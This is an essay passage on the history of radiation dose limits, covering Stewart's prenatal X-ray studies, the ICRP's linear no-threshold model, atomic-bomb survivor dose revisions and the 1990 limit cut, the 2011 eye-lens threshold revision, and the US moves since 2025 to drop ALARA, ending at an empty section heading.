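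The obvious objection was that a grieving mother might search her memory harder than other mothers. William Court Brown, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill tried to avoid this problem by starting from hospital records. In 1960 they reported on about 39,000 children whose mothers had had X-rays in pregnancy. Nine had developed leukaemia, compared with 10.5 expected at the ordinary rate. If X-rays doubled the risk, 21 cases would be expected, and as few as nine would be very unlikely. But if X-rays raised the risk by 40%, about 15 cases would be expected, and nine or fewer would occur by chance about one time in twelve.

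In 1962 Brian MacMahon published a study of 734,243 children born in the northeastern United States. It also used medical records instead of mothers' memories, which answered the main criticism of Stewart's method. He found about 40% more cancer deaths among children X-rayed before birth. This effect is smaller than the one Stewart found, but it fits both his data and the British records reasonably well.

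In 1970 Seymour Jablon and Hiroo Kato reported on about 1,300 Japanese children exposed in the womb to radiation from the bombs. One had died of cancer before the age of ten, compared with 0.75 expected deaths. Some of these children had received much more radiation than a diagnostic X-ray gives, so the result was a serious problem for Stewart's conclusion. However, the researchers could have missed children who died in the chaotic years just after the war.

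Klos and Rentetzi report that the medical establishment largely dismissed Stewart's findings. They cite her biographer, Gayle Greene, who held that Doll had worked to discredit her and that some critics attacked her personally. Any unfair treatment of Stewart has no bearing on whether the X-rays caused the cancers, and Doll had published data that gave him a scientific reason for doubt. He later changed his position, concluding in a 1997 review with Richard Wakeford that a dose of about 10 millisieverts before birth increases the risk of childhood cancer.

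### Slow protection for pregnant workers

By 1907, experimenters had seen radiation stunt and deform animal embryos. In 1954, James Yamazaki and his colleagues described the children of 98 women who had been pregnant when the atomic bombs fell. Children whose mothers had been closest to the explosions had high rates of small heads and intellectual disability. These injuries came from damage to the developing brain rather than inherited mutations, so this evidence of harm did not depend on Muller's theory.

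The American committee warned about the foetus in its 1949 report, and a few years later Failla's subcommittee was considering whether pregnant women should have a separate limit. Yet the 1958 rules did not include one. They allowed 3 rem every 13 weeks, so a woman could receive 9 rem (90 millisieverts) during a pregnancy, about nine times the dose from one of the examinations Stewart had studied. Her own tissue would have shielded the foetus from some of the radiation.

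Klos and Rentetzi date the ICRP's first specific advice on pregnant women to 1965, although the commission's own history puts it in 1956–57. The difference may lie in what counts as specific. In 1965 the commission set numerical limits of 1.3 rem to the abdomen in any 13 weeks for women of reproductive age, and 1 rem for the rest of the pregnancy once a doctor had diagnosed it.

Klos and Rentetzi attribute the delay to unresolved scientific disputes and institutional caution, and reject the idea that the commission was ignorant of the risk. Their explanation seems right but incomplete. The dispute over Stewart's work concerned cancer after a dose of around 10 millisieverts, and nobody seriously doubted that much larger doses could injure an embryo. The commission could have set a limit between those doses without first deciding whether Stewart was right.

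### The ICRP's assumption in 1966

Klos and Rentetzi say that the ICRP adopted the linear no-threshold model in 1959, the year it published its 1958 recommendations. At that point the commission treated the absence of a threshold for leukaemia as the most cautious possibility. It committed more firmly in the recommendations it agreed in September 1965 and published in 1966, because it could see no practical alternative to the linear assumption for protection purposes. It acknowledged that the assumption might be wrong, but thought it unlikely to underestimate the risk.

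Assuming a straight line with no threshold was a sensible way to set rules when the evidence could not distinguish a low threshold from none. A committee that assumed a threshold would have had to say where it was, and the leukaemia data were not enough to locate it. The straight line also let the commission estimate the risk at any dose, including doses far too small to study directly. Like the UN committee before it, the commission treated these estimates as an upper limit on the risk at low doses.

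The commission also needed to estimate the line's slope. It estimated that each rem would cause about 20 cases of leukaemia in a million people. It had much less information about other cancers, so it assumed that together they would roughly equal leukaemia. That gave a total of 40 cases per million people per rem, or 0.4% per sievert. On that estimate, a worker who received 5 rem in a year had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal cancer as a result, compared with 1 in 500 on the ICRP's 1990 estimate.

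So the supposed upper limit was about ten times too low, even though the straight-line assumption may well have been cautious. In 1965 only twenty years had passed since the bombs, too short a time for most cancers other than leukaemia to appear.

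## Atomic-bomb survivors, revised doses and the 1990 cut

By 1977 the ICRP had raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer from 0.4% to about 1% per sievert, and it used the new figure to defend the existing limit for workers. By 1990 the estimate had risen another three- to fourfold, mainly because of new results from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That year the commission cut the limit from 50 millisieverts a year to an average of 20, while the United States, which had the same results, kept its limit at 50.

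### The 1977 system

The ICRP's 1977 recommendations set out three rules that specialists still use. The first, justification, is that nobody should introduce a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it brings a net benefit. The Bureau of Standards' staff had applied much the same test to shoe-fitting fluoroscopes in 1940. The second, ALARA, is to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable. The third is that no individual's dose may exceed the limit.

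The commission wanted managers to apply ALARA by adding protection until the next step would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a plant's managers value each sievert of dose avoided, added up over all their workers, at $100,000. A shield that spares twenty workers 5 millisieverts each saves 0.1 sievert, so it is worth up to $10,000. Because this calculation uses only the total dose, it could leave a few people with very high doses, which the limit on individual doses is meant to prevent.

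To defend the limit, the commission compared radiation work with industries that had a good safety record, where on average no more than 1 worker in 10,000 died from the job each year. Surveys of large groups of radiation workers had found an average dose of about 5 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the limit. At 1% per sievert, the average worker's risk was:

0.005 Sv × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 a year.

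This was well within the range for safe industries. The commission added that a fatal accident shortens a worker's life by about 30 years, whereas a cancer caused by radiation at work would shorten it by about 10.

However, the comparison with safe industries justified the average dose but not the limit. A worker who received the full 50 millisieverts had a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the ceiling for a safe industry. The commission replied that safe industries also contain some unusually dangerous jobs, and that few people would receive the full dose year after year. It would accept many workers receiving doses near the limit for long periods only if a careful cost-benefit analysis supported it. Its defence of the limit therefore depended on employers keeping most doses far below it.

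It also depended on the risk estimate. The ICRP thought it "unlikely that any major hazard" had escaped notice, because researchers had by then followed heavily exposed groups for up to 30 years. It reaffirmed its risk figures in its *Statement from the 1978 Stockholm Meeting*, and again in 1980 and 1984.

### The public limit falls first

The commission used a similar argument for the public. It inferred from everyday risks, such as those of public transport, that people would probably accept a risk of death between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year. If the risk of death is 1% per sievert, the upper end of that range corresponds to 1 millisievert a year.

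Even so, the ICRP kept the public limit at 5 millisieverts a year in 1977. It applied the limit to the group of people likely to be most exposed, such as those living next to a nuclear plant, and expected the average dose to the public to stay below 0.5 millisieverts a year. If some people received high doses for many years, it advised keeping their lifetime average to 1 millisievert a year.

In Paris in March 1985, the ICRP made 1 millisievert a year the principal limit. It still allowed 5 in some years, provided that the lifetime average did not exceed 1 a year. This fivefold cut was a stricter application of reasoning the commission had published in 1977. The commission had not raised its estimate of the cancer risk. A year earlier, it had reviewed several papers with higher estimates and found no reliable evidence for a change.

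### The Life Span Study

Most of what specialists know about radiation and cancer comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the two atomic bombs since 1950. It covers about half of all the survivors who had been within 2.5 kilometres of the explosions, according to Gentner's *Report on the Recently-Updated Study of Cancer Mortality in the A-Bomb Survivors*. Researchers compare survivors who received large doses with those who received little or none, so both groups come from the same cities and lived through the same war.

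*Risk Estimates for Carcinogenic Effects of Radiation* (Upton, 1991), prepared for the ICRP, describes the survivor study as it stood when the commission was revising its limits. The study covered about 76,000 people with individual dose estimates. Women made up 59% of them, and ages in 1945 ranged from infancy to over 90. The average dose was 0.24 gray, and the highest were about 6 gray. By the end of 1985, 5,936 of the survivors had died of cancer, and researchers attributed about 340 of those deaths to radiation.

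Nobody was wearing a film badge when the bombs fell, so researchers had to reconstruct each survivor's dose. Interviewers asked them where they had been and what had stood between them and the explosion. Physicists then calculated how much radiation the bomb had released, how much had travelled that far through the air, and how much had passed through the building and the person's body.

The study has two main weaknesses as a guide to risks at work. The survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas workers receive theirs over decades. And because the follow-up began five years after the bombings, it missed the people who died first, and those who remained may have been hardier than average. But no other exposed group that large included both sexes and all ages. The next best evidence came from some 14,000 British arthritis patients, a group Lewis had also used. They were mostly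 men and already ill, and the radiation had reached only part of the body.

### More deaths and a different projection

The number of cancer deaths that researchers attributed to radiation rose from 205 by 1975 to 340 by 1985. Most of the early cases had been leukaemia, which peaked within about ten years, but the slower solid cancers were still increasing. In 1966 the ICRP had assumed that radiation would cause about as many other cancers, in total, as leukaemias. By 1985 these other cancers were causing more than three times as many extra deaths per year as leukaemia for a given dose.

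In 1977 the commission had greatly underestimated the risk of cancer in several organs. Upton compares its figures with newer ones based on reports from the United Nations committee and the US National Academy of Sciences. For every 10,000 people who each receive 1 sievert, the estimate for leukaemia rose from 20 deaths to 85 and the estimate for lung cancer from 20 to 100. The commission had no separate 1977 figure for cancers of the digestive tract, which it included in an allowance of 50 deaths for all remaining organs. The new figure for the digestive tract alone was 150.

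These are lifetime estimates, but most of the survivors were still alive in 1985, so researchers had to predict how many more would die of cancer because of the radiation. They could use either of two models. An additive model assumes that a given dose adds the same amount to a person's risk of dying of cancer each year for the rest of their life. A multiplicative model assumes that the dose raises the person's ordinary risk by a fixed percentage. The ordinary risk climbs steeply with age, so the multiplicative model predicts many more deaths among people who were exposed young.

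The survivors aged 10 to 19 in 1945 provide a test. The table shows how a dose of 1 gray affected their risk of dying from cancers other than leukaemia.

| Age at death | Risk compared with unexposed people | Extra deaths per 10,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 1.66 times | 2.0 |
| 40–49 | 1.59 times | 5.8 |
| 50–59 | 1.68 times | 13.9 |

The middle column barely changes, while the right-hand column rises sevenfold. This fits the multiplicative model well and the additive model badly.

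The evidence was weaker for people exposed as small children, who had only reached their forties by 1985. Among the British arthritis patients, deaths from cancers other than leukaemia and colon cancer were 38% higher than expected between 5 and 25 years after treatment, but only 7% higher after 25 years. If the survivors' extra risk faded in the same way, the multiplicative model would predict too many deaths. Both the UN committee and the American academy nevertheless based their projections on the survivors, which was reasonable because few of the patients' doses had been measured individually.

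### The 1986 dosimetry

Researchers had calculated the survivors' doses with a 1965 system. According to that system, the Hiroshima bomb had released a large number of neutrons, which do more damage than gamma rays for the same absorbed dose. In 1986 a joint American and Japanese committee replaced the system with one that gave far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima, somewhat more gamma radiation there, and slightly less at Nagasaki.

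The number of cancers had not changed, so removing the neutrons meant that gamma rays must have caused more of them. Suppose that the old system gave a group of survivors 0.30 gray of gamma rays and 0.02 gray of neutrons, and that neutrons count ten times as much. The weighted dose is:

0.30 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.50 sievert.

If the new system gives 0.34 gray of gamma rays and 0.002 gray of neutrons, the weighted dose is:

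0.34 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.36 sievert.

The same deaths now follow from a smaller dose, and the risk per sievert is about 1.4 times as high.

The figures in this example are invented, but the ICRP also accepted a factor of 1.4 for the real change. Preston and Pierce (1987), in *The effect of changes in dosimetry on cancer mortality risk estimates*, found a larger increase, of 75 to 85%, when they measured exposure where each survivor had been. The increase was smaller for the dose to the organs, and it depended on how heavily they weighted the neutrons.

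Under the old system, radiation seemed to cause more cancer per unit of dose at Hiroshima than at Nagasaki, and specialists had attributed the difference to the neutrons. Under the new system, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so researchers could no longer use the survivors' data to estimate how harmful neutrons are to people.

### How much each change contributed

The UN committee's estimates for a single large dose can be used to roughly separate the causes of the increase. In 1977 it put the lifetime risk of fatal cancer at 2.5% per gray, using the additive model. In 1988 the same model gave 4 to 5%, because of the new doses and longer follow-up, while the multiplicative model gave 7 to 11%.

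The ICRP's *Statement from the 1987 Como Meeting* (1988) divides the first of these steps further. The new dosimetry raised the risk by a factor of about 1.4. Longer follow-up, particularly of people who had been under ten in 1945, and some other changes in the analysis brought the total to about 2. Switching to the multiplicative model roughly doubled it again:

1.4 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 4.

By this estimate, the change in projection model accounted for about half of the rise and the revised doses for about a quarter. These shares are approximate, partly because the longer follow-up was also the reason for changing the model. Even so, the revised doses were probably not the main cause, though they received much of the attention at the time.

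In animals, a dose of gamma rays or X-rays usually causes fewer cancers when it arrives slowly, by a factor of between 2 and 10. To allow for this, the ICRP halved the risk estimated from high doses in 1990, as it roughly had in 1977. Without the halving, the 1990 estimate for workers would have been about 8% per sievert instead of 4%. The human evidence for halving was thin. Women who had received many small doses from chest X-rays generally developed about as much breast cancer as women who had received the same total at once.

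### The commission waits, and Britain does not

The ICRP discussed the new dosimetry at Como in September 1987 but did not change its limits. It accepted that the estimated risk to a population of all ages had about doubled, but expected a smaller increase for workers, because they are all adults. It had not yet decided between the projection models, and it wanted to wait for the UN and American reviews. The commission saw little danger in the delay, since ALARA should already be keeping most doses far below the limit. It also pointed out that it had cut the limit for the public two years earlier.

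Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government, acted on the same information later in 1987. It told employers to keep workers' average doses well below the legal limit of 50 millisieverts, three years before the ICRP changed its figure. The Board could do this without knowing the exact risk because a doubling of the estimated risk was enough to undermine the 1977 defence of the limit, and because advice to employers is easier to revise than an international standard.

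The ICRP had a reasonable case for waiting, because the question it left open turned out to matter more than the effect of the revised doses. If it had cut the limit in proportion to the new dosimetry alone, it would have chosen about 35 millisieverts and had to cut it again three years later.

### Choosing 20 millisieverts

By 1990 the 1977 argument, which compared radiation work with safe industries, no longer worked. At 4% per sievert, a worker receiving the average dose of 5 millisieverts a year had an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the ceiling for a safe industry. The ICRP stopped basing its limit on that comparison and asked how much risk over a working life would be just short of unacceptable. It had already, at Como, described its limits as marking the "borderline to risk levels that must be considered unacceptable".

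The table shows the choice in simplified form. It multiplies several possible yearly doses by 47 years of work, from age 18 to 65, and applies the 1977 and 1990 estimates of the risk of fatal cancer. The results are slightly too high, because some workers would die of other causes first.

| Dose every year (mSv) | Total by age 65 (mSv) | Risk of fatal cancer at 1% per sievert | Risk at 4% per sievert |
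|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 470 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 940 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 1,410 | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 2,350 | 2.4% | 9.4% |

Under the old limit, a worker who received the full dose every year would have about a 1 in 11 chance of dying from the radiation. At 20 millisieverts a year, the chance would be about 1 in 26. The ICRP also counted harm other than death. For workers, it added 0.8% per sievert for non-fatal cancers and another 0.8% for serious inherited disorders, which brought the total to 5.6% per sievert.

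To keep the estimated risk at its 1977 level, the commission would have had to set the limit at about 12 to 16 millisieverts. It chose a higher limit, with a calculated risk of 3.8%, compared with the 2.4% previously estimated for the old limit. The biology therefore did not determine the choice, and the cut offset only part of the rise in the risk estimate. A worker at the new limit was safer than one at the old limit only because the old limit had been more dangerous than anyone realised.

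In the preface to its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP lists trends in safety standards, as well as new biology, among its reasons for revising its advice, along with a wish to keep that advice as stable as the new information allowed. A cut to 12 millisieverts a year would have followed the risk estimate more closely but disrupted more workplaces. The ICRP instead limited the average dose over five years and allowed up to 50 millisieverts in any one of them, which gave employers some room for unusually demanding jobs.

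The risk estimate for a given career was also uncertain. Upton quotes the American academy's projection that 10 millisieverts a year from age 18 to 65 would cause fatal cancer in 3% of workers, compared with 1.9% in the table. The academy had not halved its figures for solid cancers. It also expected each worker who died this way to lose about 16 years of life, whereas the ICRP had assumed 10 in 1977.

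The commission left the public limit at 1 millisievert. For the whole population, including children, it estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. A person who received 1 millisievert therefore had an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000, five times the upper end of the range the commission had called acceptable in 1977.

### Why American law stayed at 50

In a 2005 draft of its next recommendations, the ICRP noted that nearly all countries had adopted its 1990 limits in law. The main exception was the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued rules in 1991 that cut the public limit to 1 millisievert but kept the limit for workers at 50 millisieverts.

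One reason was that the agency had spent more than a decade rewriting its rules to match the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, and it finished within months of the ICRP replacing them. Starting again would have taken years more. The agency also saw no urgent need for a lower limit, since ALARA was already keeping the average worker's dose far below 50 mSv.

Cost was still a concern in May 2009, when American delegates at a meeting of an international committee asked what it had cost other countries to adopt the 1990 recommendations (NEA, 2019).

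The argument from ALARA is weaker than it looks. If hardly anyone receives more than 20 millisieverts a year, keeping the higher limit does little harm, but lowering it would also cost little. A lower limit would benefit the few people whose doses are high, and an average doesn't show how much they receive. But the ICRP had used much the same argument at Como to justify waiting, so the American regulators' reasoning was not unusual.

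The American NCRP capped lifetime dose at 10 millisieverts multiplied by age, which allows a 65-year-old a total of 650 millisieverts, compared with 940 under the ICRP's rule. The NCRP was stricter than the ICRP about a career, but more lenient about a single year. American law did not include the cap, so it permits 2,350 millisieverts between 18 and 65. Using the same risk estimate for all three, a worker who received the maximum dose would have a chance of fatal cancer of about 2.6% under the NCRP's cap, 3.8% under the ICRP's rule and 9.4% under American law.

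### The estimate since 1990

Researchers later extended the follow-up to 1990 and, Gentner reports, added 10,536 survivors whose doses had become available. The additional cases made it possible to study smaller doses. Pierce and Preston (2000), in *Radiation-Related Cancer Risks at Low Doses among Atomic Bomb Survivors*, examined about 7,000 solid cancers among 50,000 people who had received less than 0.5 sievert. They concluded that the data gave useful risk estimates for doses as low as 0.05 to 0.1 sievert. A worker exposed at today's average limit accumulates that much in two and a half to five years, though much more slowly than the survivors did.

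The doses changed once more, but only slightly. Preston, Pierce and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of recent changes in atomic bomb survivor dosimetry on cancer mortality*, report that the main change was an increase of about 10% in the gamma-ray doses in both cities, which by itself lowers the risk per unit of dose by about 9%. They also report that the revision did not restore a large number of neutrons at Hiroshima for survivors with low doses. Many specialists had expected that change, which would have reopened the question the 1986 system had settled.

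In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP reduced its estimate of the total harm to workers by a quarter, from 5.6% to 4.2% per sievert, but kept the limit at 20 millisieverts. The estimate for inherited disorders fell from 0.8% to 0.1%, and the estimate for cancer, which the commission now calculated differently, fell from 4.8% to 4.1%.

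## The lens of the eye: a biological threshold revised in 2011

In 2007 the ICRP put the threshold for cataracts that impair sight at 5 gray for a single dose and more than 8 gray for a dose spread over time. In April 2011 it replaced both figures with 0.5 gray and cut the yearly limit for workers' eyes from 150 millisieverts to an average of 20. (For X-rays and gamma rays, one gray to the lens equals one sievert.) This cut came from a corrected estimate of the dose at which harm begins, whereas earlier cuts for workers had combined new evidence with changing views of acceptable risk.

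### How radiation clouds the lens

The lens has no blood supply and sits inside a closed capsule. A single layer of cells covers its front surface. Cells near the edge of this layer divide throughout life and turn into long, transparent fibres. Radiation can damage the DNA of these cells without killing them. Their descendants form faulty fibres, which tend to move to the back of the lens and cloud it there. Eye specialists call this a posterior subcapsular opacity. Steroids and diabetes can also cause this type of cataract, but it is much less common in old age than other types.

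ICRP Publication 118 (Stewart et al.) cites animal experiments that support this account. Radiation cataracts did not form when experimenters stopped the cells from dividing or shielded the part of the lens where they divide.

Specialists classed cataract as a tissue reaction because visible clouding seemed to require damage to many cells. In mice, the number of tiny dots in the lens rises in proportion to the dose. If many dots have to merge before they impair sight, a small dose leaves only harmless ones. But a single damaged cell that keeps dividing might produce a group of faulty fibres. In that case cataract would occur by chance, like cancer, and would have no threshold.

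### Why the old threshold was too high

The old figures were based largely on a 1957 study by Merriam and Focht. They searched clinical records and found 100 patients with radiation cataracts and 73 who had received radiation to the head but had clear lenses. No patient with a cataract had an estimated dose below 2 gray, and the lowest dose for cataracts that kept getting worse was about 5 gray. This looked like a natural boundary, and standards relied mainly on it for several decades.

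Only 33 of the patients had received less than 2 gray, and doctors had last examined them about nine years after treatment on average. Finding no cataracts among 33 people is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%. Merriam and Focht would have needed about 300 people to rule out a rate of 1%. Cataracts also take longer to appear after smaller doses, so such a short follow-up misses low-dose cases in particular and can make it look as if there is a threshold when none exists.

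Doctors also missed cases because of how they defined a radiation cataract. In 1959 Qvist and Zachau-Christiansen examined 56 people who had received radium treatment for birthmarks as infants. They counted four radiation cataracts, all at 6.9 gray or more, and took 6.9 gray as the threshold. They also found an opacity in someone who had received 0.1 to 0.35 gray, but decided it was not a radiation cataract. A 40-year-old who had received 6.4 gray had a cataract too, but they classed it as "senile". They may have been quicker to blame other causes at lower doses because they expected radiation cataracts only at high ones.

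The atomic-bomb survivors show how the estimate changed as the follow-up grew longer. The figures in the table are from Stewart and colleagues.

| Examined | Years after the bombs | People | What doctors looked for | Estimated threshold (sieverts or gray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 4 | 1,000 | radiation cataracts | none calculated, as there were no unquestionable cases |
| 1963–64 | 18–19 | 1,983 | opacities | about 1.5 |
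| 2000–02 | 55–57 | 701 | opacities | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 2000–02 | 55–57 | 3,761 | past cataract surgery | 0.1 |

Eye examinations also improved. In the 1960s, doctors mostly used a slit lamp, a microscope with a narrow beam of light, only when a simpler instrument had already shown a problem. By 2000 they were using slit lamps routinely and photographing the lenses, and researchers had better dose estimates.

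Experiments on rats avoid most of these complications. Short experiments had suggested a threshold of about 2 sieverts, close to the one then accepted for people. When researchers followed rats for 64 weeks, about a third of a normal lifespan, 0.1 gray of X-rays was enough to cause measurable clouding.

### The studies behind the new figure

Neriishi and colleagues' 2007 study of cataract surgery in atomic bomb survivors mattered most because people seldom have a cataract removed unless it affects their sight. Of the 3,761 survivors studied, 479 had had the operation. The odds of surgery were 39% higher at 1 gray than at zero dose (95% confidence interval 24% to 55%). The data were compatible with any threshold from zero to 0.8 gray, but not with one of 5 gray.

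The evidence was weaker for survivors who had received less than 1 gray. Their odds rose at almost the same rate, but chance could explain the increase. The low threshold therefore depended partly on extending a straight line down from higher doses. Later analyses of cataract surgery among survivors gave thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gray.

For slow exposures, the ICRP relied mainly on a study of 8,607 men and women who had cleaned up after the Chernobyl accident. Worgul and colleagues had the workers' eyes examined 12 and 14 years later. The workers were 33 on average during the clean-up, an age at which ordinary cataracts are uncommon, and 94% had received less than 0.4 gray over a period of months.

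About a fifth of the workers had early clouding at the back of the lens, and it was more common at higher doses. The estimated thresholds were between 0.34 and 0.5 gray, and the data ruled out anything above about 0.7. The doses were a weak point, since most came from official records that researchers had corrected using a small number of laboratory measurements. The examiners also differed in how often they reported opacities. Worgul's team adjusted for this but could not check individual cases, because nobody had photographed the lenses.

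The problem was more obvious among doctors who guide instruments through blood vessels while watching live X-ray images. An international study of 116 cardiologists, nurses and technicians found posterior opacities in 38% of the cardiologists and 21% of the other staff, compared with 12% of people who did not work with radiation. None of the opacities was serious enough to need surgery. A study in Malaysia found posterior opacities in 29 of 56 cardiologists and 5 of 11 nurses, compared with 2 of 22 unexposed people.

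These results are alarming, but they provide little evidence about a threshold of 0.5 gray. The cardiologists in the international study had received an estimated average of 6 sieverts if they wore no eye protection, which is above even the old threshold of 5 for detectable opacities from slow exposure. The better evidence against the old threshold comes from the other staff, at about 1.5 sieverts, and from the Malaysian doctors, at 3.7 gray.

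The doses were a bigger surprise, because 6 sieverts over twenty years averages 300 millisieverts a year, twice the limit then in force. In an early report on the international study, 12 of the 18 doctors with lens changes seldom or never wore eye protection. Many of these doctors would have been safer if their hospitals had enforced the old limit.

### The decision of April 2011

Before the ICRP revised its threshold, Germany's radiation-protection commission had concluded from the new studies that the threshold was very probably below 0.8 gray (SSK, 2009), though German law still allowed 150 millisieverts a year. The ICRP had said in 2007 that the lens might be more sensitive than it had thought, but it waited for more data before changing its figures.

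On 21 April 2011, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Commission on Radiological Protection approved a threshold of 0.5 gray for the lens and a limit for workers of 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The worker limit uses the same numbers as the commission's 1990 limit for the whole body. The commission announced the new threshold and limit before it had dealt with the consultation comments on the supporting report by Stewart and colleagues. It did not change the limit for the public, because hardly anyone outside radiation work could accumulate 0.5 gray to the eyes in a lifetime.

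The lens studies estimated the dose at which risk begins to rise, using statistical models that assumed flat risk below that dose. They did not directly measure the ICRP's working threshold, which is the dose that harms about 1% of people. The ICRP chose 0.5 gray as a round figure near the middle of the studies' results. This figure is also roughly consistent with the 1% definition, since a straight line through the survivors' surgery data gives about two extra operations per hundred people at that dose.

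Stewart and colleagues applied the same figure to slow exposures because the Chernobyl thresholds were no higher than those for the survivors. They acknowledged that animal experiments suggested a higher threshold for slow exposures, and attached "great uncertainty" to the values for the lens.

A worker exposed at the new limit every year would still reach the new threshold of 0.5 gray after twenty-five years, so the ICRP relies on ALARA to keep doses lower. Staying under the threshold from age 18 to 65 would require an average below about 11 millisieverts a year.

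### Objections to the new figure

Critics can fairly ask whether small opacities matter. More than 96% of people over 60 have some clouding of the lens, and most of the Chernobyl workers' opacities were too slight for them to notice. Only 90 of the 8,607 workers had reached the stages that usually affect sight. Those stages seemed more common at higher doses, but the numbers were too small to be sure. The 0.5 figure rests partly on the assumption that minor opacities progress into cataracts that impair vision, according to *Risk of Cataract Incidence in a Cohort of Mayak PA Workers*, a later study of staff at a Russian plutonium plant.

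Some evidence supports that assumption. In Taiwan, young people who had lived in buildings contaminated with radioactive cobalt had lens defects that were still growing years after they moved out. The survivors' operations are better evidence because they don't depend on how anyone grades faint clouding. But the survivors were exposed suddenly, so the objection still applies to slow exposures.

Earlier Russian reports also conflict with the new threshold. For up to 35 years, doctors monitored 1,828 workers from the same plant who had chronic radiation sickness. They had received 0.5 to 8 gray in total, and the doctors reported no radiation cataracts. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the Russian doctors counted only severe loss of sight or used different methods of examination. That is plausible, but the reports contain too little detail to check it.

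Other specialists doubt that there is any threshold. The survivors' data are compatible with a threshold of zero, but the lowest plausible value from the Chernobyl data is about 0.17 gray. The ICRP kept a threshold because nobody had shown directly that one damaged cell can cause a cataract. According to *Critical Review of Cataractogenesis and Lens Contouring in Radiation Oncology*, a newer study of people exposed to low doses in Yangjiang, China, put the threshold for one type of opacity at 0.14 gray and found no statistically significant threshold for the posterior type.

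The remaining objection was practical. IRPA (2013), the international association of radiation-protection societies, noted that the new limit had caused some concern about how to put it into effect. A cardiologist whose eyes receive 300 millisieverts a year would have to cut that dose by a factor of fifteen. Leaded glasses and ceiling-mounted screens can provide much of that reduction, but hospitals also have to measure doses near the eyes, because a badge worn under a lead apron doesn't record them. These measures cost money, but much of it goes to precautions that the busiest doctors already needed under the old limit.

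### Where the rules stand in 2026

The European Union wrote the lower limit into a directive in 2013. Japan changed its regulations in 2021, according to its Ministry of the Environment (2013, since updated). The United States still allows 150 millisieverts a year.

In 2016 the American NCRP recommended a limit of 50 millisieverts a year, a third of the existing American limit but two and a half times the ICRP's average annual limit. It judged that the data could not yet support a specific number for the threshold. In 2018 it added that cataract might be a stochastic effect.

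The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had meanwhile been considering a wider revision of its rules. When it asked for public comments in 2014, most opposed the revision, largely because the commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016. In July 2026 it proposed new changes, which would leave the lens limit at 150 millisieverts. ASNT, an American society for industrial testing, expects that these changes could take effect in early 2027.

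The NRC calls the findings on the lens preliminary and adds that its yearly limit is already less than half of the ICRP's new threshold. This comparison is misleading because the limit applies to one year and the threshold to the total dose over a lifetime. A worker who received 150 millisieverts every year would reach 0.5 gray in three years and four months. The NRC could more reasonably argue that few Americans receive doses near the limit, but the limit would still not protect those who do.

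Confusion between limits and thresholds appears in the medical literature as well as among regulators. *Eye lens opacities and cataracts among physicians and healthcare workers*, a review of the medical evidence, describes the 2011 decision as a cut in the "threshold dose" from 150 to 20 millisieverts a year, but those figures were the old and new limits.

### How large the error was

The lens is the clearest case of an expert body getting a biological threshold wrong. The ICRP aimed to prevent cataracts that impair sight both before and after 2011, and changed only its estimate of the dose that causes them. That estimate fell by a factor of ten for a single exposure and at least sixteen for a slow one. The old estimate for opacities too slight to affect sight was much closer to the new threshold, at 0.5 to 2 gray for a single dose.

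By 2007 the ICRP had known for decades that cancers could take a lifetime to appear, yet its cataract threshold still relied on patients whom doctors had followed for less than ten years. The lens limit left almost no margin for such an error, because 150 millisieverts a year over 47 years of work adds up to about 7 gray, just under the old threshold of 8. The 1941 radium limit had a twelvefold margin and stayed in place after a similar discovery of harm at lower levels.

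## The American move since 2025 to relax radiation protection, and the dispute over low doses

American regulators have long defended limits higher than the ICRP's partly by pointing to ALARA, the rule that keeps most workers' doses far below the limit. Since 2025 the US government has been removing ALARA. The main yearly limits are not changing, so the dispute is mostly about doses below them, where harm is hardest to detect.

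### From the executive order to the proposed rule

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of expanding American nuclear power from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It required the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months and "adopt science-based radiation limits" (quoted in McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The NRC had to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which an employer need do nothing more.

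According to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order said that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, giving the example that nuclear plants have to protect people against doses smaller than those from nature. This is weak as a biological argument, because natural radiation is not necessarily harmless. The NRC cites an official estimate that natural background, including radon, gives a person about a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of fatal cancer. The economic case is stronger, since removing a very small dose can cost more than it is worth.

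In July 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for energy research, published *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public Based on Current Scientific Evidence*. It proposed raising the limit for the public. According to the NRC, this was partly to make people more willing to accept radiation. The NRC did not take up the proposal.

The Department of Energy moved faster, dropping ALARA from its own regulations in 2025 without a public rulemaking process, Zhang reports. Those regulations cover the department's reactors and some that contractors run for it, including those in a pilot programme for new designs. The NRC's rules apply much more widely, to commercial power plants and most civilian users of radioactive material, such as hospitals.

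In March 2026 NRC officials expected to have their new rules ready by the order's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The radiation proposal was then delayed from April to 15 July, and the public had until 31 August to comment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the final rule for 17 February 2027, and no final rule had appeared by early December 2026.

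### What the proposal keeps and what it changes

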